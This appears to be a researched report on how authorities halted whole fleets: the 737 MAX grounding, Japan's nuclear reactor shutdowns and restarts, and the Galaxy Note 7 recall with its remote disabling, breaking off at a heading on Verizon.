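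On the morning of 13 March, Canada changed its mind about grounding the 737 MAX. Its officials had seen no evidence linking the two crashes until about 6 a.m., when they received satellite tracking data for both flights. An official wrote at 6:48 that the tracks had some similarities, according to emails obtained by Global News, and the transport minister, Marc Garneau, announced a grounding about five hours later. More than 50 countries had already acted by then, and *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies* (Wingrove, 2019) described Canada as one of the FAA's last allies.

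Each order made it harder for other countries to keep flying the MAX. A regulator can ground its own country's airlines and close its airspace to foreign aircraft. Once Europe had done both, a Turkish or American airline that still had permission at home could not fly its MAXs to Paris. The orders also made waiting harder to justify. On 11 March a regulator that did nothing was following the FAA, whose judgment other countries normally accepted because the FAA had certified the aircraft. Two days later it would have had to explain to passengers why it trusted an aircraft that most of the world had grounded.

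### What changed the FAA's mind

The FAA grounded the MAX at 3 p.m. in Washington on 13 March, exactly 24 hours after the European order took effect. It was the last major regulator to do so.

Bahrami later told the committee's investigators that Boeing asked for an urgent call that morning and overlaid the tracks of the two flights on a screen. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found part of the flap mechanism in the retracted position. MCAS operates only with the flaps up, so this wreckage suggested that the software could have been active. Bahrami ended the call, walked to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet.

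Aireon, which collected the satellite data, had sent tracking information to the FAA on 11 March, as PaxEx.Aero (2019) reported, so the agency had held the raw data for two days before it acted. The FAA said that it acted on a "newly refined" version, and the evidence from the wreckage was new. Elwell said the refined track made the resemblance clear to all parties, according to Claims Journal (2019).

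Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. On 12 March one of them drafted a risk analysis that put the danger to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted at the time that this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. David Shepardson of Reuters reported these findings from a 2023 review by the inspector general. The engineer never completed the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because detailed flight data was missing. Greg Wallace of CNN reported from the same review that competing data suggested different systems had caused the two crashes. Officials had mixed evidence, but by waiting for better data they let passengers keep flying on an aircraft that might have a lethal fault.

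It is hard to say how far foreign pressure influenced the FAA, because the new evidence and the FAA's near-total isolation came on the same day. Boeing recommended a suspension on 13 March, while saying it still had full confidence in the aircraft. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing said it was acting partly to reassure the flying public. That reason has little to do with satellite tracks, so pressure clearly affected at least the manufacturer.

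President Donald Trump announced the grounding, and *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) presented it as his decision. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) also says that Trump ordered it, under pressure from airlines, pilots, foreign governments and the families of the dead. However, Elwell signed the order, and the statute gives the FAA's administrator the power to issue it. Like Norman Mineta in 2001, Trump announced the halt and got much of the credit for a decision that aviation officials had also reached.

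### The legal power

The FAA grounded the MAX under existing law, citing two provisions of title 49 of the United States Code, which covers transportation. Section 40113(a) lets the administrator take necessary action to carry out the agency's safety duties, including by issuing orders. Section 46105(c) lets the administrator issue an order that takes effect at once if the administrator determines that there is an emergency related to safety in air commerce and that it requires immediate action. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

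The FAA applied a low threshold when it grounded the 737 MAX. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only similarities between the two crashes that warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". It did not name a cause or mention MCAS. The FAA could very likely have made the same order two days earlier, and perhaps after the first crash, but its own largely unwritten standard of evidence delayed it. In 2023, according to HSToday, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

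The order bound American airlines everywhere and anyone else flying a MAX in US territory. Individuals and small businesses faced civil penalties of up to $13,333 for each illegal flight, and an airline could lose its operating certificate, a far greater threat. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order allowed some flights without passengers. Owners could get permits to move aircraft to storage or repair bases, and Boeing could make the test flights it needed to show that its redesign worked.

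### How the MAX returned

The order was to last until the administrator found it no longer necessary, and the FAA had to work out what that would require.

Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues behind the two accidents, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing's new software uses both flight control computers at once so that each can check the other. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

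Some of the delay came from faults that nobody had been looking for. In January 2020 the updated flight computers failed to start properly on a test aircraft, although the software had passed simulator tests. In April Boeing announced two more software problems, one of which could have caused a runaway stabiliser without MCAS being involved. The FAA also proposed fines over weakened parts that Boeing had allegedly fitted to the wings of 178 MAXs. The fleet would presumably have kept flying with some of these defects if regulators had not grounded it for a different reason.

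On 6 August 2020 the FAA published a draft airworthiness directive setting out the corrections and invited public comment. It approved the amended design on 17 November. The next day Dickson signed the final directive and an order ending the grounding. Almost two years earlier, Boeing officials had talked of having a fix in six weeks.

The cancellation released the fleet in stages. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), new aircraft could fly as soon as the FAA had certified them to the new design. For MAXs already registered in the United States, the grounding ended two days later, when the government published the directive, but the directive barred each aircraft from flying until its owner had made the corrections. Airlines also had to complete maintenance and train their pilots. The FAA now required simulator training,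 whereas Boeing had proposed before the second crash to teach pilots about MCAS with written material alone.

The FAA could not order foreign airlines to modify their aircraft. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) relied instead on the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum standards. The agency could restrict a foreign MAX's access to US airspace if the aircraft's home regulator had not required the new design or something equally safe.

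Other regulators decided for themselves when the MAX could return. EASA lifted its ban on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, after reviewing the design independently and setting some conditions of its own. China's regulator approved the modifications in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. A year into the grounding, Claims Journal (2020) quoted the view that regulators' ready acceptance of each other's work "has been shaken". Countries grounded the MAX within three days without agreeing on the evidence, but took more than two years to agree that it was safe. Trade relations between China and the United States may have prolonged the last part of that delay.

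The American grounding lasted 616 days, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. The FAA says its review took 20 months. Sterman and Quinn say the grounding lasted 21 months, which is consistent with counting to the first American passenger flight at the end of December.

### What it cost Boeing and the airlines

The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Reuters, and customers cancelled orders throughout the halt. The FAA's order prohibited flying but not production, so Boeing kept building MAXs for nine months and parked about 400 that it could not deliver. It then suspended production from January to May 2020.

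American Airlines had only 24 MAXs in a fleet of more than 900 when the first one crashed. It and other airlines still had to cancel thousands of flights because airlines keep few spare aircraft. Some kept older jets they had planned to retire. A small airline that had planned its growth around the MAX was in much greater difficulty than American.

From March 2020 the pandemic left airlines with far more aircraft than they needed, and for many of them a MAX that could not fly was one less aircraft to pay for. Some used the long delay to cancel orders they no longer wanted. The cost of the grounding's last eight months is therefore difficult to separate from the cost of the collapse in travel, both for Boeing and for its customers.

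### Other halts of a single aircraft type

The FAA had grounded aircraft types before. In 1979 it grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after an engine tore away from one at Chicago and the aircraft crashed. It lifted the order after about a month, when investigators had traced the accident to a faulty maintenance procedure, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Airlines could correct the procedure without a new aircraft design.

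In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires that had killed nobody, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) recalled. The 787 returned after about three months with a stronger battery enclosure and other changes meant to contain a fire. Investigators did not finish their report until November 2014. This case makes the FAA's position in 2019 harder to defend, because in 2013 the agency acted on a pattern of failures before a fatal accident and before anyone had fully explained the cause.

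The FAA acted much faster when a MAX failed again. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours. After gathering information for several weeks, it approved an inspection, and each aircraft could return to service once it had passed. The plug's design was sound, so workers could inspect each aircraft for the fault and fix it. The FAA dealt with the factory separately by refusing to let Boeing expand MAX production, auditing the company and giving it 90 days to plan improvements in quality control, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*.

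On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo jet, an MD-11, lost its left engine and the structure holding it during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and several people on the ground. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on Boeing's advice, and the FAA made the grounding compulsory the next day. It soon also grounded the DC-10, the older model the MD-11 was based on. The MD-11 was an old design with few operators left, and UPS retired its fleet early instead of waiting for a repair, which made the halt permanent for those aircraft.

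The Airbus case began when an A320 suddenly pitched down on a flight from Mexico to New Jersey on 30 October. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight control computers. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, and EASA required the work before each aircraft's next passenger flight. Most needed only the previous version of the software, which a technician could load in two or three hours. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

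The A320 fleet was about fifteen times the size of the MAX fleet, yet nearly all of it was flying again within days because Airbus could return to a recent version of the software that worked and that airlines had already used in flight. Several hundred older A320s could not simply take the earlier software, and their owners had to replace the computer itself. The MAX had flown with MCAS since its first day in service, so Boeing had no earlier version to return to. Engineers had to write a safer version, and regulators had to test it, while the fleet was grounded.

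## How all of Japan's nuclear reactors went offline

In early 2011 Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity. The last of them stopped in May 2012. Japanese reactors have to shut down for inspection about every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident the reactors that shut down for inspection stayed offline. Unlike the closure of American airspace or the grounding of the 737 MAX, the halt did not begin with a fleet-wide order. Two reactors ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but otherwise the country had no nuclear power until August 2015. Most of the 54 have never restarted.

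The accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the north-east coast. The water cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and some areas are still unlivable, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026). The plant belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), one of the private, nationally regulated companies that own Japan's reactors.

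### How the fleet ran down

By mid-2011, 37 reactors were idle. The earthquake and tsunami had stopped 13 of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactor shutdowns threaten power shortages*. Twenty were down for periodic inspection and two for unplanned inspections or new equipment. The other two, at the Hamaoka plant, had shut down at the government's request.

The prime minister, Naoto Kan, made that request on 6 May, asking Chubu Electric Power Company to stop the two reactors running at Hamaoka and to leave a third switched off until the plant had better defences, such as seawalls. A government research body had estimated an 87% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the region within 30 years. When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan said that no law provided for such an order: "I have simply made a request." He said he would keep trying to persuade the company if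 it refused, according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reported that Chubu maintained Hamaoka already had adequate protection against tsunamis. Chubu's board met once without reaching a decision, then agreed to the shutdown on 9 May. Refusing would have meant defending a plant that the prime minister had just publicly called unsafe, two months after Fukushima. Chubu could also spare the reactors more easily than most companies, because nuclear power had supplied only about 9% of its region's electricity.

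Kan presented Hamaoka as a special case. One cabinet minister feared that other plants would stop "in a domino effect", according to *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. But the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, was trying to restart inspected reactors before power ran short in the summer, beginning with two at Genkai, in Saga prefecture in the south-west. Genkai's mayor had approved the restart by 4 July, as World Nuclear News' *Mayoral blessing for Japanese restart* (2011) reported, and the governor of Saga, Yasushi Furukawa, was ready to agree.

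On 6 July Kan told parliament that restarts needed new rules that would convince the public, including "stress tests" of the kind European countries had introduced. Genkai's mayor withdrew his approval. Furukawa said the tests had taken him by surprise, according to *Genkai mayor retracts approval of reactor restarts after 'surprise' stress tests*, and he put off his decision. Kyodo News reported in *Japan's idled nuclear reactors need to pass new safety assessment* (2011) that Genkai would have been the first plant to restart if not for this confusion.

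On 11 July, three ministers set out the new policy in *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (Edano, Kaieda and Hosono, 2011). They stated that the idle reactors were safe by the standards of existing law. Because many people remained doubtful, however, operators would have to complete an assessment that the law did not require before restarting a reactor. This examined how much margin the reactor's important equipment had against events worse than its designers had planned for. Running reactors would undergo a broader assessment without having to stop. A reactor could therefore keep generating until its next inspection without passing any new test, while an identical one whose inspection had fallen due in the spring could not restart without passing one.

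Nobody seems to have planned a long shutdown. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, hoped to finish both sets of tests by the end of 2011, according to Energia.gr's *Japan hopes to complete nuclear stress tests by yearend*. Meanwhile, reactors kept coming due for inspection, and on 22 July the broadcaster NHK reported that the 17 still running would all have to stop for theirs. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear reposted the report as *Japan could have zero reactors operating by spring 2012* (2011). Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, was the last to stop, in May 2012.

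Later accounts often make this sequence sound more deliberate than it was. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) says the government decided to stop all nuclear plants. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, says they all suspended operation so that safety measures could go ahead. But in July 2011 the government was describing how reactors would restart. It had added a condition for restarting without working out how quickly anyone could meet it, and reactors went offline one by one as their scheduled inspections came due.

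### Two reactors restart and stop again

The power shortage was worst in the Kansai region around Osaka, which had drawn 51% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Kansai Electric wanted to restart two reactors at Ohi, in neighbouring Fukui prefecture. In April 2012, support for restarts was growing in Fukui's plant towns, while opposition to the Ohi restart was growing among political leaders in Shiga, Kyoto and Osaka, according to The Japan Times' *Debate growing over ‘local’ reactor consent* (2012). These areas would receive much of the electricity but were also close enough to be harmed by an accident.

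Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, made the decision after meeting with three cabinet colleagues. World Nuclear News' *Ohi reactors cleared for restart* reported that he announced on 16 June that Ohi 3 and 4 could restart. Kansai Electric had them running in July. The national government could evidently end the halt at a particular plant when it wanted the electricity badly enough, but it did so in this way only once, for these two reactors.

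In September 2012 a new and more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), replaced the old agency, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The NRA reviewed the Ohi reactors in June 2013, found no immediate safety problem, and let them run until their next inspections, due in September. Unit 3 stopped at the start of that month and unit 4 about two weeks later. Industrial Info's *Zero Nuclear Power in Japan as Mandatory Inspection Shutdowns Kick In* described their restart date as in doubt. Japan was again without nuclear power, this time for almost two years.

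The NRA's own standards had taken effect that July. They were stricter than the old ones and, for the first time, compulsory, according to R&D World. Companies had been waiting for them and immediately applied to restart ten reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Ten Japanese units go for restart* reported. Two of these were at Sendai, in the far south-west. Observers expected each review to take several months and thought the first restarts might come in early 2014, but Sendai 1 did not restart until August 2015.

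### Who could keep a reactor shut

Stopping a reactor required nothing except the passage of time, but restarting one required several organisations to agree or at least not to object.

The NRA has the clearest legal power. A reactor that does not meet its standards may not run. In November 2024 the NRA formally rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. It can also stop a reactor it has already approved. In March 2020 Sendai 1 had to shut down because its owner missed a deadline for building a back-up control facility for use after a terrorist attack.

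Governors and mayors have an informal veto over restarts. Nakazawa and Tatsumi (2021), in *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'*, explain that local governments have no legal authority over restarts. Their influence generally rests on safety agreements with the power companies, which normally require local consent to any significant change at a plant. Some agreements require less, and at Hamaoka a supplementary document requires only consultation. Some local politicians wanted to add a consent requirement, while others thought it unnecessary because Chubu would never restart without their approval anyway. Others argued that it would have no legal effect, since the national government regulates nuclear power.

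Companies nonetheless treat the custom of seeking local agreement as binding. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body, notes that Kyushu Electric sought the agreement of Genkai town and Saga prefecture although no law required it. A nuclear company operates near the same communities for decades and needs their cooperation for evacuation planning. Overriding a governor would also give opponents a good argument in court and at the next election.

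The custom does not define who counts as local. Before 2011, companies usually needed consent only from the host town and its prefecture. After the accident, the government widened the emergency planning zone around each plant from 10 to 30 kilometres and required every municipality inside it to draw up an evacuation plan. Many of these municipalities then wanted a say in restarts. Eight cities and towns in three prefectures lay within 30 kilometres of the Genkai plant. Four of their mayors opposed restarts and the other four agreed, some with conditions. Kyushu Electric still restarted two of the plant's reactors in 2018.

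Seven municipalities in the wider zone around Hamaoka negotiated their own safety agreement, reached in 2016, but it gave them no explicit right of consent. More than 165,000 people had already petitioned for a referendum across Shizuoka prefecture, but the prefectural assembly had rejected it. Nakazawa and Tatsumi sent a questionnaire to 5,000 of the prefecture's residents in 2019, and 2,052 replied. The traditional way of obtaining local consent had little general support, and many respondents wanted to include a wider area, even the cities that use the electricity.

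People left out by this custom can go to court. In early 2016 Kansai Electric restarted two reactors at Takahama, another plant in Fukui, with the approval of the NRA, the town and the governor. On 9 March the district court in Otsu, the capital of neighbouring Shiga prefecture, granted an injunction to a group of Shiga residents. One of the reactors was already offline after a fault, and the company shut the other down the next day. No Japanese court had stopped a running reactor before. The judge found that, despite the NRA's approval, Kansai Electric had not adequately shown that the reactors were safe. The Osaka High Court lifted the injunction in March 2017, and both reactors were running again by that summer.

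Shiga had no vote on Takahama under the usual consent process, but a few dozen of its residents went to court and kept two reactors offline for more than a year. Other courts have taken similar positions. In May 2022 the Sapporo District Court ruled against restarting the three reactors at Tomari because of safety concerns, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

Boeing needed one regulator's approval before American airlines could fly the MAX again, whereas a Japanese power company needs the support of the regulator, the town and the governor at the same time, and then has to win any lawsuits. The NRA assesses equipment against written standards, while a governor may consider whether residents could evacuate in the snow or whether they trust the company. A company can't easily earn that trust by improving its equipment.

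### How Japan kept its lights on

Power companies replaced most of the lost electricity by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, partly in old plants that were expensive to run. The companies and the government persuaded customers to do without the rest.

The government set regional targets for reducing electricity use in summer, when air conditioning strains the grid most. Only three regions had targets in 2011, including a 15% target for the Tokyo region, but almost all had them in 2012. Officials asked households to use fans instead of air conditioners, or at least to set air conditioners to 28°C. They also asked people to turn refrigerators down to "medium" and recommended the energy-saving setting on heated toilet seats.

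These requests to households were voluntary, but people took them seriously. In surveys of the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. A study by He and Tanaka estimates that electricity use per person was 14.3% lower in summer and 5.9% lower in winter than it would otherwise have been. The summer blackouts the government had feared did not happen.

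Imported fuel was the largest financial cost of the halt. Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power added about ¥3.6 trillion, roughly $36 billion, to the country's fuel bill in the 2013 fiscal year. Part of that sum reflects a weak yen and high oil prices, to which most Japanese gas contracts were linked. Those prices would have added less to the bill if the reactors had been running, so it is difficult to say how much of the increase the halt caused.

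Customers paid for only some of this at first. Companies needed the government's permission to raise the regulated part of their prices, which took about two years to get because ministers feared a public backlash. Eight of the ten main companies eventually raised prices, by 5 or 6% a year on average. According to He and Tanaka, about 45% of the total increase came from these tariff changes, 35% from the cost of imported fuel and 20% from a surcharge that subsidises renewable energy. They think the accident is highly unlikely to have affected fuel prices or the surcharge. If they are right, the shutdown caused less than half of the increase.

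In the same study, He and Tanaka calculate that people saved 84 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which avoided 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The reactors had generated about 290 billion kilowatt-hours in the year before the accident, so other plants had to supply the remaining 200 billion or so. At the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, this would add roughly 100 million tonnes a year while no reactors were running, or about 8% of Japan's total emissions.

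### Deaths from cold and heat

Two groups of economists have argued that the shutdown also killed people, by making them heat or cool their homes less.

Electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others, largely because some had depended more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared how deaths in 21 large cities responded to cold and hot weather as prices changed. Where electricity had become more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The study found no such effect in hot weather. The price increases led to about 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014, which He and Tanaka scale up to about 1,100 a year for the whole country.

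The 2019 version of the study concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about cold weather. Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation from the accident, but Fukushima prefecture has also certified more than 2,300 deaths connected with the disaster's aftermath, many of them among evacuees. The estimate of deaths for the whole country exceeds that number, but the estimate for the 21 cities does not. The version published in 2021 left the comparison out of its abstract. If the halt caused less than half of the price increase, it may also be responsible for only some of the deaths that followed from higher prices.

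He and Tanaka studied the energy-saving campaigns instead. They used monthly death rates from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, leaving out the three that the earthquake and tsunami had damaged most. They sorted days into bands by average temperature and estimated, in simplified form:

monthly death rate = Σₖ (βₖ + γₖ × saving target) × (days in band k) + other terms

Here βₖ is the effect on the death rate, with no saving target, of replacing a mild day (15 to 20°C) with one in temperature band k. The main coefficient, γₖ, measures how much this effect increases as the target rises. The other terms control for the usual death rate in each prefecture and season, events that affected the whole country in a given month, and local changes from year to year. A region's target depended mainly on how much nuclear power it had used before the accident. He and Tanaka argue that this reliance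 was unrelated to how well residents coped with heat, so the targets work somewhat like an experiment.

With the average target of 8.2%, one more day above 30°C raised the monthly death rate by 0.245 per 100,000 people, compared with 0.093 without a target. Almost all the extra deaths were among people over 65. He and Tanaka put the total at about 7,710 extra deaths a year, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan, with around 60% of the extra deaths in summer. Their figures imply that about nine-tenths of the extra summer deaths came from ordinary hot days of 25 to 30°C, which are some 17 times as common as the extremely hot days their paper emphasises.

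Several checks support the result. Ambulance calls for heatstroke also rose more on hot days where targets were higher. Air pollution and the number of doctors did not change with the targets, which makes dirtier power plants or worse health care unlikely explanations. When He and Tanaka randomly reassigned the targets among places and months 1,000 times, only about 1% of the reassignments produced an effect as large as the real one.

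The total of 7,710 is less certain than this suggests. It is based on the assumption that a given target had the same effect everywhere and in every year. The estimated effect was also largest from 2013 to 2015, rather than in the first two summers, when the appeals were new and the shortage most alarming. People may have kept saving electricity while becoming less careful about the heat, but the paper does not show this.

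The two studies disagree about summer mainly because they measure different things. He and Tanaka calculate that higher prices explain only about 10 to 30% of the summer saving, so a study of prices would miss most of it. In winter, prices mattered more and the campaigns less. The two death tolls should not be added, because the regions that had relied most on nuclear power tended to have both higher targets and larger price increases.

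The number of deaths the shutdown prevented is much harder to estimate. Japan's reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years by 2011, with one accident on the scale of Fukushima. At that rate, running the 41 reactors that the earthquake had not stopped would carry about a 3% chance each year of another such accident. The accident would have to kill about 40,000 people to cause 1,100 expected deaths a year, and nearly 300,000 to match He and Tanaka's estimate. The shutdown therefore appears to have caused more deaths than it prevented.

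But a single accident is very weak evidence of how often accidents happen, and nobody knew in 2011 how many other plants had defences as poor as Fukushima's. The next accident might also have been far worse. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave parts of the Tokyo region, about 250 kilometres from the plant. There is also no agreed way to weigh the loss of a home town against an earlier death from heatstroke. Some danger remained even with the reactors off, because their spent fuel still needed cooling.

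The deaths also depended on how Japan managed the shortage. Officials asked elderly people to save electricity along with everyone else, although they were most at risk from heat. A campaign telling people over 65 to keep their air conditioners on might have saved many of them without restarting any reactors, though factories and younger households would have had to cut their use further.

### The reactors in 2026

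By June 2026 power companies had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors, up from nine in March 2020. The number running on any given day in late 2026 is probably lower, because restarted reactors still have to stop for inspections. By 2020 companies were dismantling or preparing to dismantle 24 reactors, so for those the halt has become permanent.

The most recent restart was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant in Niigata prefecture on the north-west coast. It is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. TEPCO applied to restart units 6 and 7 in September 2013, and the NRA approved their design in December 2017. The NRA then barred TEPCO from operating the plant from 2021 to the end of 2023 because of security failures, such as broken intruder detectors.

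The restart then needed the agreement of Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi. The industry ministry asked for it in March 2024, and he did not give it until late 2025. "We cannot halt the restart based merely on vague anxieties," he said in a statement reported by JAIF. He gave formal consent in December, according to Associated Press' *Japan gets local consent, clearing a last major hurdle* (2025), a day after the prefectural assembly passed a budget that included money for the restart. Unit 6 started in January 2026, more than eight years after the NRA had approved its design. By June, Japan was relying on it to help meet demand during a global oil crisis.

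Unit 7 is still offline. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO announced that it would delay the restart (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026). Work on the reactor's counter-terrorism facility is behind schedule, and the restart will be delayed by more than a year (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026).

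A shortage of storage space for spent fuel could also stop reactors that have already restarted. Japan has no permanent storage for spent fuel, and the pool at unit 6 is 88% full. Yamaguchi reports that the pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full within five years. A reactor with nowhere to put its used fuel cannot take on new fuel, so it would eventually have to shut down even if the regulator, the governor and the courts all wanted it to run.

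## The Samsung Galaxy Note 7 recall and remote disabling

Samsung stopped making the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone less than two months after it went on sale because its batteries kept catching fire. Regulators can halt a fleet of airliners or reactors through the companies that run them, but the Note 7s belonged to individual customers. Samsung recovered more than 96% of the roughly three million phones it had sold, and it used software to disable many of those that owners had not returned.

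### Two recalls in six weeks

The Galaxy Note 7 went on sale on 19 August 2016, at $850 to $890 in the United States. Reports of burning phones soon spread on social media. On 2 September, Samsung announced a voluntary recall of the 2.5 million phones it had shipped (Pressman, 2016, *Here’s How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*).

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) made the recall formal on 15 September. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) covered about one million phones in the United States, where Samsung had received 92 reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage. That is about one report per 11,000 phones, so nearly every owner had a phone that seemed to work well.

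Owners could choose a refund, a different phone or a new Note 7 with a different battery. Samsung had bought its batteries from two suppliers, its affiliate Samsung SDI and an outside company, Amperex Technology. Samsung's engineers had found a flaw in the SDI batteries that Amperex's did not have, so Samsung moved all battery production to Amperex. It began distributing replacements with the CPSC's permission a few days after the formal recall, according to Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017). Around 90% of users were choosing a new Note 7, according to a Samsung statement reposted by Digital City Review (2016).

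The first recall mostly replaced Note 7s with other Note 7s. On 5 October a replacement phone began to smoke on a Southwest Airlines plane at Louisville, Kentucky, before take-off, and everyone had to get off. More replacements reportedly caught fire that week. AT&T and T-Mobile, two of the largest American phone networks, stopped supplying the Note 7 on 9 October. The next day Samsung asked sellers everywhere to stop sales and exchanges, and on 11 October it announced that it was ending production permanently.

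The second American recall, on 13 October, covered every Note 7, about 1.9 million phones. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new since the first recall. The first notice had listed 92, so adding the new reports would give 115. The counts of burns and property damage also fell between the notices, so Samsung had presumably discarded some of the early reports.

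### Why the replacement failed

Samsung assigned 700 engineers to investigate the fires, and they tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. It also hired outside investigators, including the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose findings appear in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017).

A thin separator keeps the positive and negative electrodes of a lithium-ion battery apart. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and heats up. In the first supplier's batteries, the pouch was too small for the electrodes and damaged the negative electrode at one corner. Samsung and Exponent found this damage in every battery of that type they examined.

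The second supplier's batteries had an unrelated fault. Poor welding had left sharp ridges on a metal tab attached to the positive electrode. As the battery swelled and shrank in normal use, the ridges pressed into the negative electrode opposite. Some batteries also lacked the protective tape that should have covered the tab.

Exponent had examined the second supplier's batteries early in its investigation and found nothing wrong. The welding defect appeared only in batteries made afterwards. Samsung's evidence of safety was correct for the early batteries, but the replacement phones needed new ones, from a supplier that now had to equip the whole model. Checking each new batch might have revealed the defect, which further tests on the early batteries would have missed.

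Business Insider's *Here's Samsung's infographic that explains why the Note 7 phones exploded* attributes part of the failure to a rush to release the updated phone. This is plausible, though White does not explain why the welding deteriorated. Samsung got replacements to customers within about three weeks of stopping sales. Unlike Airbus, which could return its A320s to proven software, Samsung relied on newly made parts.

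The CPSC had approved the replacement plan but could do little to check the batteries independently. Its chairman, Elliot Kaye, said Samsung had assigned more engineers and other staff to this problem than his whole agency employed (Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*).

### The ban on aircraft

On 8 September the FAA advised passengers not to switch on or charge a Note 7 on board or put one in checked baggage. The US Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016) then banned the phone from aircraft altogether, even when switched off. The ban took effect at noon on 15 October, two days after the second recall.

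The department used a standing power over hazardous materials. The transportation secretary can impose a ban without notice or a hearing after finding an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of serious harm before a formal proceeding could finish. Anyone affected had 20 days to petition for a review. Violators faced civil penalties of up to $179,933 a day for each violation, and possibly prison.

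Airlines had to warn passengers before boarding and turn away anyone who would not give up a Note 7. Airline staff announced the ban until 10 January, which also publicised the recall. Samsung sent staff to the 22 largest American airports to help people return their phones. Air passengers already pass through a few controlled gates, so the ban was much easier to enforce than a general ban on using the phone would have been. However, it did not address the danger from phones charging at home.

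### Disabling the phones

A recall notice could not force owners to stop using their phones. In mid-September the analytics firm Apteligent found that people were using their Note 7s almost as much as before the first recall. Replacement Note 7s were not yet available in the United States, and many owners may have preferred to wait for one. After the second recall they could no longer get another Note 7, so returning the phone meant giving up a model they liked because of a danger few had experienced.

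Samsung could still reach the phones through software updates. Its first measure, in South Korea in September, was to limit battery charging to 60% (Weiss, 2016, *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues*). This made the phone less convenient and probably less dangerous. White found that a short circuit in a highly charged battery of the second type could lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery's own heat drives further heating.

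Samsung announced the same limit for the United States on 4 November, along with a reminder that appeared whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. On 9 December it announced an update that would stop American phones from charging at all, making them useless once the battery ran down. Samsung planned to begin sending the update on 19 December, and said it was meant to increase participation in the refund and exchange programme.

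Infopackets' *Samsung Note 7 to be Disabled Remotely* reports that an update in Britain limited charging to 30%, while carriers in New Zealand agreed to cut the phones off from their networks. A charging limit addresses the fire risk directly but only works if the phone installs the update. Carriers can block a phone without the owner's cooperation, but the owner may still be able to charge it and use it over Wi-Fi.

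### Verizon's refusal

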